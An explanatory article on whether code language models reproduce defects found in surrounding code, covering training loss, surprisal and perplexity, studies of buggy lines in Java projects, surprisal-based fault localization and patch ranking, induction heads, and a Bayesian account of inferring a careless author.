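# When code models reproduce the defects of the code around them

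## Background: what a code model is trained to do, and what counts as reproducing defects

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Its developers first train it on large collections of existing source code, much of it from public repositories, only to predict what comes next in a file. What comes next is usually correct, because most published code works. But some of it has bugs, and a model that has learned to predict what comes next may continue buggy code with more bugs. How often this happens matters because programmers mostly use these models to extend existing software, which contains bugs.

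### Tokens and the training loss

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, short strings that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (University of Washington, *Tokenization*, 2026). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, found that a tokenizer built for English wasted tokens on indentation. Adding tokens for runs of spaces cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

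Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares that forecast with the token that actually followed. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the loss for a passage of T predictions as an average:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

An optimization procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make this number smaller. At each position the model receives the true preceding text, not its own earlier guesses. Suppose a training file contains a bug in line 10 and the same bug again in line 40. The model receives line 10 with its bug, and to get a low loss at line 40 it must give the repeated bug a high probability. The loss does not depend on whether the program runs. Jurafsky and Martin say of text in general that this kind of training cannot enforce correctness.

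Each term in the sum, −log p, is the surprisal of one token. A short example shows how the related measures fit together. Suppose a function walks through a list of n items in positions 0 to n − 1. The loop should begin `while i < n:`. A common slip is `while i <= n:`, which runs the loop once too often and reads past the end of the list. With invented probabilities, the correct line might look like this:

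| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| `while` | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| `i` | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| `<` | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| `n` | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| `:` | 1/2 | 1 bit |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/256 for the whole line, and adding the surprisals gives 8 bits. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal, here 8/5 = 1.6 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy, here 2^1.6, or about 3.0. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-entropy as "average surprise" and perplexity as "how many choices". On this line, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

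If `<=` has probability 1/16 and the other probabilities stay the same, the faulty line has a total surprisal of 11 bits, a cross-entropy of 2.2 bits per token and a perplexity of about 4.6. That one token makes the faulty line one-eighth as probable as the correct line.

Papers on software often shorten cross-entropy to "entropy" and call code with a low value "natural". Some use natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms, which changes the unit but not the perplexity. Comparing perplexity between models requires more care, because it depends on how each model's tokenizer divides the text.

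### From probabilities to programs

A code model generates a program one token at a time, with each token chosen from a probability distribution and added to the text before the next is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature below 1 brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. The model produces a raw score for each token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, four tokens have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at temperature 1. The leading token's probability rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1.

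Dividing the scores by a temperature τ raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/τ. In the loop above, `<` is eight times as probable as `<=`. At temperature 0.5 it becomes 64 times as probable, and at 0.2 more than 30,000 times. Low temperature therefore makes the most probable token even more probable, whether or not it is correct.

To judge the finished program, researchers usually run unit tests, small checks that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The standard score is pass@1, the estimated probability that one sampled program passes all its tests. Chen and colleagues defined the general version, pass@k, for k attempts. They drew n samples per problem, counted the c samples that passed, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

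pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples, drawn without replacement, all fail. For k = 1 the estimate reduces to c/n, so 50 passes in 200 samples give 25%. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred attempts, where more varied samples help.

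The HumanEval benchmark has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem. By late 2025 the best models scored above 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). A pass means only that the tests found no error, so a later version, HumanEval+, keeps the same problems and adds more tests.

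### Base models, post-training and agents

A model with only next-token training is called a base model. Most people use models that have also gone through post-training. In instruction tuning, developers continue training with the same loss on examples of requests and good responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, to make the better kind more likely. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further option for code, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed check of the answer, such as a set of tests, replaces a learned estimate of what people prefer. This method rewards correctness directly, whereas instruction tuning promotes it only through the choice of examples.

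*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as StarCoder's training stages. For Qwen3-Coder, a newer model, it also lists reinforcement learning and training on whole repositories, so results from older experiments on base models may not carry over to models trained like Qwen3-Coder.

The context, meaning everything the model receives before it writes, also varies with the product. A completion tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests code at the programmer's cursor, and its context may include the code after the cursor as well as the code before it. Developers prepare models for this with fill-in-the-middle training, which removes a section of a file and has the model restore it from the code on either side.

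A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads a repository, edits files and runs commands over many steps. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) describes one step as a context, an action, a result from outside, and a continuation. The agent's context therefore fills with existing files, test output and its own earlier edits. If one of those edits contains a bug, the model continues from a context that includes the bug, though a failed test may expose it.

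### What counts as a defect, and as reproducing one

A defect is any flaw in code. A bug is a defect that makes the program behave wrongly, and a vulnerability is one that an attacker can exploit. The two need different checks, because a database query built by inserting a user's input directly into its text may return the right rows in every unit test and still let an attacker run their own commands.

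Researchers cannot inspect every line by hand in a large study, so they identify defects indirectly. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) counted a line as buggy if a programmer deleted it in a change whose description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". That rule misses bugs nobody has fixed and includes some harmless lines that were deleted along with faulty ones.

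The defect level is the share of code units that contain a defect, and it depends heavily on the unit. For example, if a 200-line file has ten functions and two of them contain one faulty line each, its defect level is 1% by line and 20% by function.

Models make mistakes even in clean files, so a model that writes a bug may not have reproduced one. The evidence for reproduction is the context gap, which is the difference in the share of correct or secure outputs when a model does the same task with clean context and with flawed context. In *Coding in a Bubble* (2026), a study of how models adapt existing code, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 53.2% when the code contained context bugs (errors in fitting it to its new surroundings) and 68.7% when it did not, a context gap of 15.5 percentage points.

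### Three claims about flawed code

Three statements about probability are easy to confuse:

1. Buggy code is less probable than correct code on average.
2. A flaw is more probable after flawed code than after clean code.
3. After flawed code, the flaw is more probable than the correct continuation.

Three claims about flawed code require different comparisons. To show that buggy code is less probable on average, as Ray and colleagues did for Java, a researcher pools lines from many places. To show that flawed context makes a flaw more probable, the researcher takes one flaw and changes the code before it, testing whether p(flaw | flawed context) > p(flaw | clean context). To show that the flaw is more probable than the correct code, the researcher keeps the flawed context constant and compares two continuations, testing whether p(flaw | flawed context) > p(correct | flawed context).

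All three can hold at once. Return to the loop, and suppose that in some files the earlier loops already contain the `<=` slip. The probabilities are again invented:

| Next operator | After clean loops | After loops with the slip |
|---|---|---|
| `<` (correct) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| `<=` (bug) | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| anything else | 7/16 | 1/4 |

Suppose a corpus contains 1,600 such places after clean loops and 200 after flawed ones, and operators occur exactly as often as the model predicts. There are then 800 correct operators and 100 bugs after clean loops, and 50 correct operators and 100 bugs after flawed ones. The average surprisal is (100 × 4 + 100 × 1)/200 = 2.5 bits for a bug and (800 × 1 + 50 × 2)/850, or about 1.06 bits, for the correct operator, so buggy code is clearly less predictable across the corpus. But after flawed loops the bug is eight times as probable as it is after clean ones,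 and twice as probable as the correct operator, so a greedy decoder would write `<=` in all 200 of those places.

Flawed context can also make a bug more probable without making it the most likely continuation. Suppose that after flawed loops `<=` has probability 0.2 and `<` has 0.4. The bug is now about three times as probable as after clean loops, but greedy decoding still writes the correct operator every time. Sampling at temperature 1 produces the bug in one case out of five, and at temperature 0.2 the correct operator is 32 times as probable as the bug. When the bug is more probable than the correct operator, as in the table, greedy decoding writes the bug and lowering the temperature makes matters worse. With the table's numbers, the bug is 32 times as probable as the correct operator at temperature 0.2.

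Most tasks have many correct solutions. If three correct versions have probability 0.2 each and one faulty version has 0.3, the most likely single program is faulty, even though 60% of samples are correct. Pass@1 measures the total probability of all correct versions, so it cannot alone show which program is most probable. The result for GPT-4o is consistent with flaws becoming more probable after flawed code, though some of the extra failures may be new errors rather than copies. It does not show that the model usually reproduces the flaw, since more than half of the programs still passed.

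Whether a model appears to favor a bug or its fix can depend on how the preference is measured. *Model See, Model Do* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 16,899 one-statement bugs from Java projects, giving them the real code that preceded each bug. StarCoder2-7B assigned the fix lower perplexity than the bug in 57% of pairs when neither version appeared in the training data, and in 51% when both did. But the models' own completions matched the historical bug far more often than the fix.

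Length may explain part of the mismatch. Perplexity averages over tokens, but the probability of writing a line is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and fixes in this collection tended to be longer than the bugs. At 1.6 bits per token, a seven-token line is about nine times less probable than a five-token line of equal perplexity. The study also required an exact match, so a correct line in different words counted as neither bug nor fix. The study shows that a bug can outrank its fix. It did not sort the preceding code into clean and flawed, so it does not show that flawed context was the cause.

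Chen and colleagues predicted in 2021 that a model trained this way would complete "confused code with confused code", even if it could write better code, and an experiment with buggy examples in the prompt supported this prediction. The remaining questions are when flawed code makes further flaws more likely, when those flaws become more likely than the correct continuation, and how large both effects are.

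## Corpus measurements: buggy code is less predictable on average

A language model can predict code because programmers repeat themselves. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured how much they do, using n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. With n = 4, it estimates the probability of a token d after the tokens a, b and c by counting sequences in a training corpus:

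p(d | a, b, c) = count(a b c d) / count(a b c)

After `for(i=0;i<10`, for example, most Java programmers write `;i++){`, so the counts make that continuation very likely. A sequence that never occurs in the training corpus would get a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. To avoid this, the models use smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen sequences.

Hindle and colleagues used ten Java projects and a collection of English texts, training models on 90% of each corpus and testing them on the remaining 10%. Cross-entropy on the English texts began at about 10 bits per token for a model with no context and fell to just under 8 bits (a perplexity just under 256) for the longest contexts. On Java it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits (a perplexity under 4).

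Java's strict grammar might have explained the difference, so the researchers also tested each project's model on the other nine projects. Cross-entropy was always lowest when a model was tested on its own project. Each project therefore has its own habits, such as how it names things, writes loops and orders function calls. Code that follows these habits is predictable, even if the habits are bad.

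### Buggy lines in ten Java projects

If most code in a project is correct and repetitive, a mistake should often break a pattern. Ray and colleagues tested this in 2015 on 8,296 bug-fix commits (a commit is a saved set of changes) from ten Java projects, including the search engine Elasticsearch and the database Derby. They treated the lines that programmers deleted in a fix as buggy and the lines they added as fixed. They left out commits that deleted no lines or more than 30, which gave them 88,058 buggy lines and 204,242 fixed lines to compare with about 58 million unchanged ones.

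The researchers scored each line by averaging the surprisal of its tokens under an n-gram model trained on other files of the same project. The model had a cache that made sequences from the file under test more probable, and it used the tokens after each position as well as those before it. A model that writes from left to right lacks the later tokens, so these scores only approximate the ones that would determine its output.

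Buggy lines were more surprising than other lines, and the fixed lines were less surprising than the buggy lines they replaced. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, in bits per token.

| Fixes included (lines deleted per file) | Buggy lines minus other lines | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Drop from buggy to fixed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 1.67 to 1.80 | 0.56 | 1.52 to 1.62 |
| up to 5 | 1.41 to 1.48 | 0.47 | 1.19 to 1.26 |
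| up to 10 | 1.13 to 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| up to 20 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| up to 30 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.53 to 0.58 |

A gap of 0.8 bits means that a typical token on a buggy line was a little over half as probable as a typical token elsewhere. That is a large difference in averages, but individual lines vary much more. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference in averages by the spread of the individual values. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.26 would mean that a random buggy line is more surprising than a random other line about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the smallest fixes, with a d of 0.56, the figure would be about 65%.

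Ray and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks for larger fixes because programmers mix other edits into them, so some of the deleted lines were not buggy. This is plausible, but they did not sort the deleted lines by hand to check. It is also possible that larger bugs are more often design errors, in which each line looks ordinary. A smaller check on three C and C++ projects found similar gaps of about one bit for fixes of up to 15 lines.

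Two fixes in Netty, a Java networking library, show why buggy code is less predictable on average and why some bugs are exceptions. In one, a programmer had called the method `setSuccess` in a file that had already used `trySuccess` three times. The faulty line scored 5.96 bits and the corrected line 1.34. In the other, a programmer had copied a statement from elsewhere and forgotten to change the variable `maxChunkSize` to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied statement was already in the corpus, so the faulty line scored only 2.70 bits, while the corrected one scored 8.45. In both cases the line that matched existing code was more predictable, but in the second case that line was the faulty one.

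### Bugs that look ordinary

For the 2016 conference version of the paper, Ray and colleagues collected new data, with 7,139 fixes, and traced each buggy line to the commit that introduced it. Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits and other lines 5.34, with the same small effect size of 0.26. Because the researchers knew when each bug began, they could also sort bugs by age.

The surprising bugs were mostly short-lived. Lines whose bugs lasted less than about nine months were more surprising than lines whose bugs lasted nine months to two years (d = 0.62) or longer (d = 0.75). Fixing a short-lived bug lowered a line's score by about 2.7 bits on average. The drop was between 0.09 and 0.18 bits for the middle group, and there was no reliable drop for the oldest bugs. The median buggy line had survived for 23 months.

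Ray and colleagues suggest that surprising bugs may be easier for programmers to spot and diagnose, or may cause failures that users run into sooner. In either case, the bugs that remain in a mature code base are disproportionately predictable, and a model asked to extend that code base will encounter more of them than the overall average suggests.

The method counts bugs nobody has fixed as ordinary lines, and the same result makes this problem more serious. If bugs that take years to fix look ordinary, bugs that nobody ever fixes probably do too, and the true gap in predictability between buggy and correct code would then be smaller than the measured one. In the 2015 paper, the researchers had seen no reason to think that unfixed bugs differ in predictability from the ones they had counted. For the 2016 paper, they checked 300 commits by hand and found that their keyword method had classified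 96% correctly. That check covered whether the programmer had described the commit as a fix, not whether every deleted line was faulty.

### Surprisal as a bug finder

A small average difference can still be useful if it helps programmers decide where to look first. Ray and colleagues compared surprisal with PMD and FindBugs, two static bug finders, which search for known error patterns without running the program. They used each method to rank a project's lines from most to least suspicious, plotted the share of bugs found against the share of lines inspected, and measured the area under the curve. Inspecting lines at random finds, on average, x% of the bugs in x% of the lines, so the expected area for the first 5% of lines is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125.

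In the 2015 data, raw surprisal beat random inspection by only 17% at the 5% budget, though it was nearly twice as good at 20%. Some kinds of line are surprising whether or not they are correct. Method declarations, for instance, usually introduce new names. The researchers therefore compared each line only with others of the same syntactic type, and gave more weight to types that had contained more bugs in the past. The adjusted score did more than twice as well as random inspection at 5%, but part of that gain came from the bug history, not the language model.

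On 32 releases of five Apache Software Foundation projects, the adjusted score performed about as well as PMD or FindBugs. Ranking the tools' warnings by priority, and then by surprisal within each priority level, gave the best average result. The size of the benefit depends on how credit is given for finding a bug. In the 2016 data, at a 5% budget and with bugs of every size counted, the adjusted score beat random inspection by 77% when credit was proportional to the share of a bug's lines flagged. The advantage disappeared when flagging any one line earned full credit, because random inspection easily hits some part of a large bug.

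Bugs are also rare. The 2015 data contain about 660 unchanged lines for every buggy one. A method that doubled the concentration of bugs among the lines it flagged would still flag roughly 330 correct lines for each buggy line.

### From n-grams to neural models

An n-gram model predicts each token from only the few before it, so it lacks the context to recognize a bug that depends on code 20 lines earlier. *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lanchantin and Gao, 2018) repeated the test with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier text. It compared about 10,000 buggy lines from one project, Elasticsearch, with an equal number of other lines. The buggy lines averaged 1.65 and the others 1.59, and the network separated the two groups only slightly better than an n-gram model.

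These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the network predicted characters instead of tokens. The measure, as the paper defines it, also averages the model's uncertainty before each character, not the surprisal of the character that followed. Lanchantin and Gao also thought their training and test data were too similar. The difference is in the same direction as the one Ray and colleagues found, but the study is weak evidence about its size.

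In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) used much larger models: InCoder (6.7 billion parameters), StarCoder (15.5 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). They tested them on 395 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with tests and the developers' fixes. For each file, they hid one line at a time and had the model score that line from up to 2,048 tokens of surrounding code. They then ranked the lines by average surprisal and counted how often the faulty line came near the top.

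The comparison method was spectrum-based fault localization, a standard technique that runs the tests and flags the lines that failing tests execute more often than passing tests do.

| Method | Faulty line ranked first | Faulty line in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-based localization | 24 | 94 |
| InCoder surprisal | 38 | 116 |
| StarCoder surprisal | 9 | 55 |
| Code Llama surprisal | 5 | 41 |
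| Spectrum-based top six, reordered by InCoder | 55 | 141 |

InCoder ranked the faulty line first for about 10% of bugs and in the top five for 29%. This is impressive for a method that runs no tests, but for most bugs, at least five other lines ranked as more surprising than the faulty one. The largest of the three models did much worse than the smallest. Yang and colleagues attribute InCoder's lead to its training, which focused on filling gaps using the code on both sides, although the other two models can also fill gaps.

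Surprisal worked best as a supplement to the tests. Spectrum-based localization often gives several lines the same score, and surprisal can break those ties. With TransferFL, a stronger localization tool, reordering the top six lines by InCoder's surprisal put more faulty lines in the top five (182 instead of 145) but fewer in first place (57 instead of 69).

### Ranking repairs, and the Chart-4 example

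Yang and colleagues also used surprisal to judge proposed patches. They defined the entropy-delta of a patch as the average surprisal of the original code minus that of the replacement, so a positive value means the patch made the code more predictable.

Chart-4, a Defects4J bug in a Java charting library, illustrates this. The code called a method on an object without first checking that the object existed. The faulty line scored 1.59 with InCoder. The developer added the check `if (r != null)` and rewrote the line to use `r`, which lowered its score to 1.34, so the entropy-delta of the correct patch is 1.59 − 1.34 = +0.25. TBar, which generates repairs from templates, produced two wrong patches. One failed the tests and had an entropy-delta of −0.39. The other stopped the crash and passed every test but did not do what the developer intended, and its entropy-delta was −1.18.

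Surprisal ranked the correct patch first. In this case it was a better guide than the tests, because the correct patch and the second wrong patch both passed them. But surprisal ranked the wrong patch that failed the tests above the wrong patch that passed, so it did not simply track test results. In its default order, TBar reached a passing patch on its 19th attempt. With the patches sorted by entropy-delta, both passing patches were among the first six.

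The pattern held for larger sets. Sorting by entropy-delta moved 60 of 72 test-passing patches closer to the front of TBar's queue, saving a mean of 24 test runs per bug but a median of only five. Among 1,290 patches that all passed their tests, covering 197 bugs, entropy-delta ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs, compared with 85 for Shibboleth, a tool built for this purpose. In a further set of 2,147 patches, Yang and colleagues classified a patch as correct if its entropy-delta was positive, which recognized 76% of the correct patches and rejected 62% of the incorrect ones. The other 38% of incorrect patches passed their tests and were no less predictable to the model than the buggy code they replaced.

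Some of the success may come from memorization. Defects4J is public, and the models may have seen the developers' fixes during training, which would make those fixes less surprising for reasons unrelated to correctness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tried to limit it by scoring newly generated patches that are not available online, but a correct generated patch may closely resemble the published fix.

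Yang and colleagues call the assumption that predictability amounts to correctness "specious", for several reasons. Models are trained to imitate existing code, which includes bugs. They also generate and score code one token at a time, so they may favor a subtly wrong solution spread over several readable lines over a correct but dense single line, because each token of the longer version is easier to predict. Correctness also depends on information that may not be in the file, such as what the developer wanted and how the program behaves when it runs.

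The last reason applies to any model, however good. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, and a programmer writes `total > 100` instead of `total >= 100`. Both are ordinary code, so unless the rule appears in the context, even a perfect predictor of code has no basis for giving the wrong one a low probability. A better model can learn which operator programmers use more often in such places, but that does not show which one this shop needs.

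### Correct code that surprises models

Surprising code is often correct. Ray and colleagues found a harmless line in Facebook's software kit for Android that created a new logger and scored 9.89 bits, higher than any of the faulty lines in their published examples. It scored high because the project had not contained such a line before.

Code can also be less predictable to a model because it is hard to read. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) studies "atoms of confusion", which are short, valid constructions that programmers often misread. An example is `int R = ++V1 - 2`, which changes one variable while computing another; the clearer version uses two statements. Across 72 pairs of code snippets, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had significantly higher perplexity on the confusing versions. The paper also compares these scores with recordings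 of brain activity from 24 people reading the same code. Within the confusing snippets, regions with higher perplexity tended to produce stronger brain responses associated with confusion (a correlation of 0.47). In the clean snippets there was almost no relationship (0.05).

The confusing versions were all correct. Earlier studies have linked atoms of confusion to bug-prone code, so a model's high surprisal on them may be a useful warning, but it indicates poor readability at least as much as bugs.

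A token's position also affects how predictable it is. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) scored 50 Java methods with several models and found that the most extreme values came near the beginning of a method, where the model had little context. Abdelsalam and colleagues had the same problem and excluded names and type declarations from their search for confusing regions. In a study of bugs, this effect could make a correct line at the top of a file look more suspicious than a faulty line further down. Comparing a bug with its fix in the same place largely avoids the problem, and scoring each line from the code on both sides, as Ray and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did, partly avoids it.

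Rong and colleagues also found that a few tokens can dominate an average. In a typical category of token, the 95th percentile of perplexity was about 75 times the median, and many of the extreme values came from rare names, literal values and type names. Suppose a correct line has nine easy tokens with a surprisal of 0.5 bits each and one new name with a surprisal of 12 bits, for an average of 1.65 bits. A faulty line with the same nine easy tokens and a wrong `<=` with a surprisal of 4 bits averages only 0.85 bits, so the correct line looks about twice as suspicious as the faulty one.

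Rong and colleagues found that perplexity over a whole snippet was a poor predictor of how well people understood it. For the 50 methods, the correlation between perplexity and difficulty was 0.18, which could easily be chance. They also examined 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code easier to understand, and the original version had the higher perplexity in only 47% of cases.

Borg and colleagues obtained a similar result for code quality. They took 5,000 Python solutions to programming competitions, all of which passed their tests, and divided them by CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has problems such as deep nesting or overly complex functions. CodeScene, where two of the researchers work, sells tools based on this score. For five models with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters, the difference in perplexity between healthy files (a score of 9 or more)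 and unhealthy ones was negligible, and which group had the higher perplexity varied by model.

But when Borg and colleagues asked the same five models to restructure each file without altering its behavior, all five broke the tests more often on unhealthy code. The most reliable, Qwen3-Coder, broke the tests for 28% of the unhealthy files and 19% of the healthy ones. The coding agent Claude Code made mostly cautious edits and broke the tests for about 5% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Competition code is not typical of working software, and the files differed in more than their health scores. Still, the five smaller models wrote correct code less often when the existing code was unhealthy, even though their perplexity on that code barely reflected its quality.

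## Theory: why matching flawed context can be the likeliest continuation

A mistake can be rare across a corpus and still be the best prediction in one file. Next-token training rewards a model for using anything in the context that helps it predict what follows, and earlier mistakes can help in two ways. In pattern copying, the model repeats a specific construct from the context, such as the `<=` in a loop. In quality inference, the mistakes are evidence that the file's author was careless, so the model gives more probability to careless code in general, including kinds of mistakes that have not appeared yet. Chen and colleagues' 2021 prediction about confused code is compatible with both.

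### Copying with a cache

Code repeats itself more within a file than across files. Most loops begin `for (int i`, but in some files `for (int size` is more common, an example from *A deep language model for software code* (2016). An n-gram model averages over its whole training corpus and misses such local habits. In 2014 Zhaopeng Tu and colleagues proposed a remedy, the cache model, which Ray and colleagues later used to score buggy lines. It combines the n-gram model of the corpus with another that counts only sequences from nearby code:

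P(token | prefix) = γ/(γ + H) × P_global + H/(γ + H) × P_cache

The prefix is the few tokens just before the one to predict, and H is the number of times the prefix has already occurred nearby. P_global is the token's probability in the corpus, and P_cache is the share of those occurrences that the token followed. The two probabilities have equal weight when H equals the constant γ, and P_cache has more weight when H is larger.

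Suppose γ is 1, and a flawed token has a global probability of 0.05 but has followed every nearby occurrence of this prefix, so P_cache is 1. After one occurrence, the flawed token's probability is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.53, which is about ten times its global probability and more than the probability of all other tokens combined. After three, it is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.76.

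A larger γ makes the model slower to follow the file. If the correct token has global probability c and has not occurred nearby, and the flawed token has global probability f, the flawed one becomes more probable when H > γ(c − f). With c = 0.9 and f = 0.05, one occurrence is enough when γ is 1, but it takes five when γ is 5. The flawed token is less likely when the file is inconsistent. If the prefix has occurred three times, twice with the correct token and once with the flawed one, then with γ = 1 the flawed token has a probability of 0.26 and the correct one has 0.73.

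The formula does not account for whether the nearby code is correct. A cache favors the correct method in the Netty file that had already used `trySuccess` three times, but it favors the error in a file full of mistaken uses of `<=`. This local repetition is more typical of code than of ordinary prose. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that adding a cache did not improve n-gram predictions of English.

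However, the cache needs an exact match. After several loops that begin `while i <= n:`, it has no count for a prefix that ends in `while j`, so it misses the pattern when a single variable is renamed. Current code models do not need an exact match.

### How transformers copy

Current code models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Within the layers, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together complete repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier and A appears again, the pair makes B more likely.

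Suppose a file contains `i <= n` and the model has just written another `i`. When the model processed the earlier `<=`, an attention head in a lower layer recorded at that position that the preceding token was `i`. At the new `i`, a head in a higher layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability that `<=` comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including names that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized sequences don't help.

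"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also proposes that some attention heads find earlier tokens that only resemble the current ones and predict something similar to what followed them. That would let a model carry `<=` over from a loop on `i` to a loop on `j`, and perhaps reuse a way of building a database query with a different table and different variables.

The evidence that induction heads help models use earlier text is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the same point in training at which the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much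 of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. A later study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), reports the effect of switching off all the induction heads in somewhat larger models that were predicting artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and dropped severely in one with 3 billion, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

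Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for attention heads that copy mistakes. They gave language models up to 40 worked examples of a text classification task, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, followed by a new case. In some prompts, every example was consistently mislabeled, with each class given another class's name. Averaged over 14 datasets, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 65.5% accurate after correct examples and 37.4% accurate after wrong ones.

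GPT-J could have lost accuracy by copying the wrong labels or by answering at random. On tasks with more than two labels, these produce different errors. GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had used for that class, reaching twice the initial rate after 40 examples, so copying explains at least part of the drop in accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues then read the model's prediction after each layer. Up to about layer 13, accuracy was similar after correct and wrong examples. After that, it fell when the examples were wrong, so stopping at layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. In the later layers, they found heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and promoted those labels. They called these false induction heads. Removing five of them, about 1% of the model's heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and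 wrong prompts on average and hardly affected accuracy after correct examples. The researchers had selected the five on a toy dataset, so the heads were not specific to one task.

This is causal evidence of copying, but it comes from tasks with text labels and many consistently wrong examples. Halawi and colleagues argue that programmers' errors can be consistent too, since an inexperienced programmer might use the wrong method name every time. Removing the heads left more than half of the gap, so other heads or other explanations may account for the rest. Removing them from working models could also hurt performance on useful tasks, which similar heads help with. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives deciphering and base-8 arithmetic as examples.

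### Inferring a careless author

Copying explains why a bug recurs, but not why badly built database queries in a file might lead a model to omit an unrelated check. The omission would follow if the model had learned that some programmers make more mistakes than others and used the context to estimate how error-prone the file's author was.

The mathematics comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The paper models each training document as having a hidden property, called a concept, that shapes the whole text. For example, a prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then break off after "Marie Curie was". A biography could continue in many ways, but the earlier sentences point to text that gives nationalities, so "Polish" becomes likely. The model's prediction is an average over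 all possible concepts, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt, so the model never has to identify the concept outright.

If the hidden property is the type of author, the prediction becomes:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, type) × p(type | context)

The sum runs over the types of author. By Bayes' rule, p(type | context) is proportional to p(context | type) × p(type), which is the probability that this type of author would write the context, multiplied by how common the type is.

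Suppose careful authors wrote 80% of files and put a flaw in 5% of their functions, while careless authors wrote the other 20% and put a flaw in 30% of theirs. Suppose also that, for a given author, a flaw in one function does not affect the chance of a flaw in the next. With no context, the flaw rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

Now let the context contain three flawed functions. A careful author produces three in a row with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, and a careless one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Multiplying by how common each type is gives 0.0001 and 0.0054, so the probability that the author is careless is 0.0054/0.0055, or about 98%. The expected flaw rate of the next function is then 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 29.5%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

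| Functions in the context | Probability of a careless author | Flaw rate of the next function |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 10% |
| one flawed | 60% | 20% |
| three flawed | 98% | 29.5% |
| one flawed, two clean | 45% | 16.2% |
| three clean | 9% | 7.3% |

Flawed functions change the prediction more than clean ones do, because even careless authors write mostly clean functions. Three flawed functions nearly triple the predicted flaw rate, while three clean ones lower it by about a quarter. One flawed function among three still raises the rate well above 10%.

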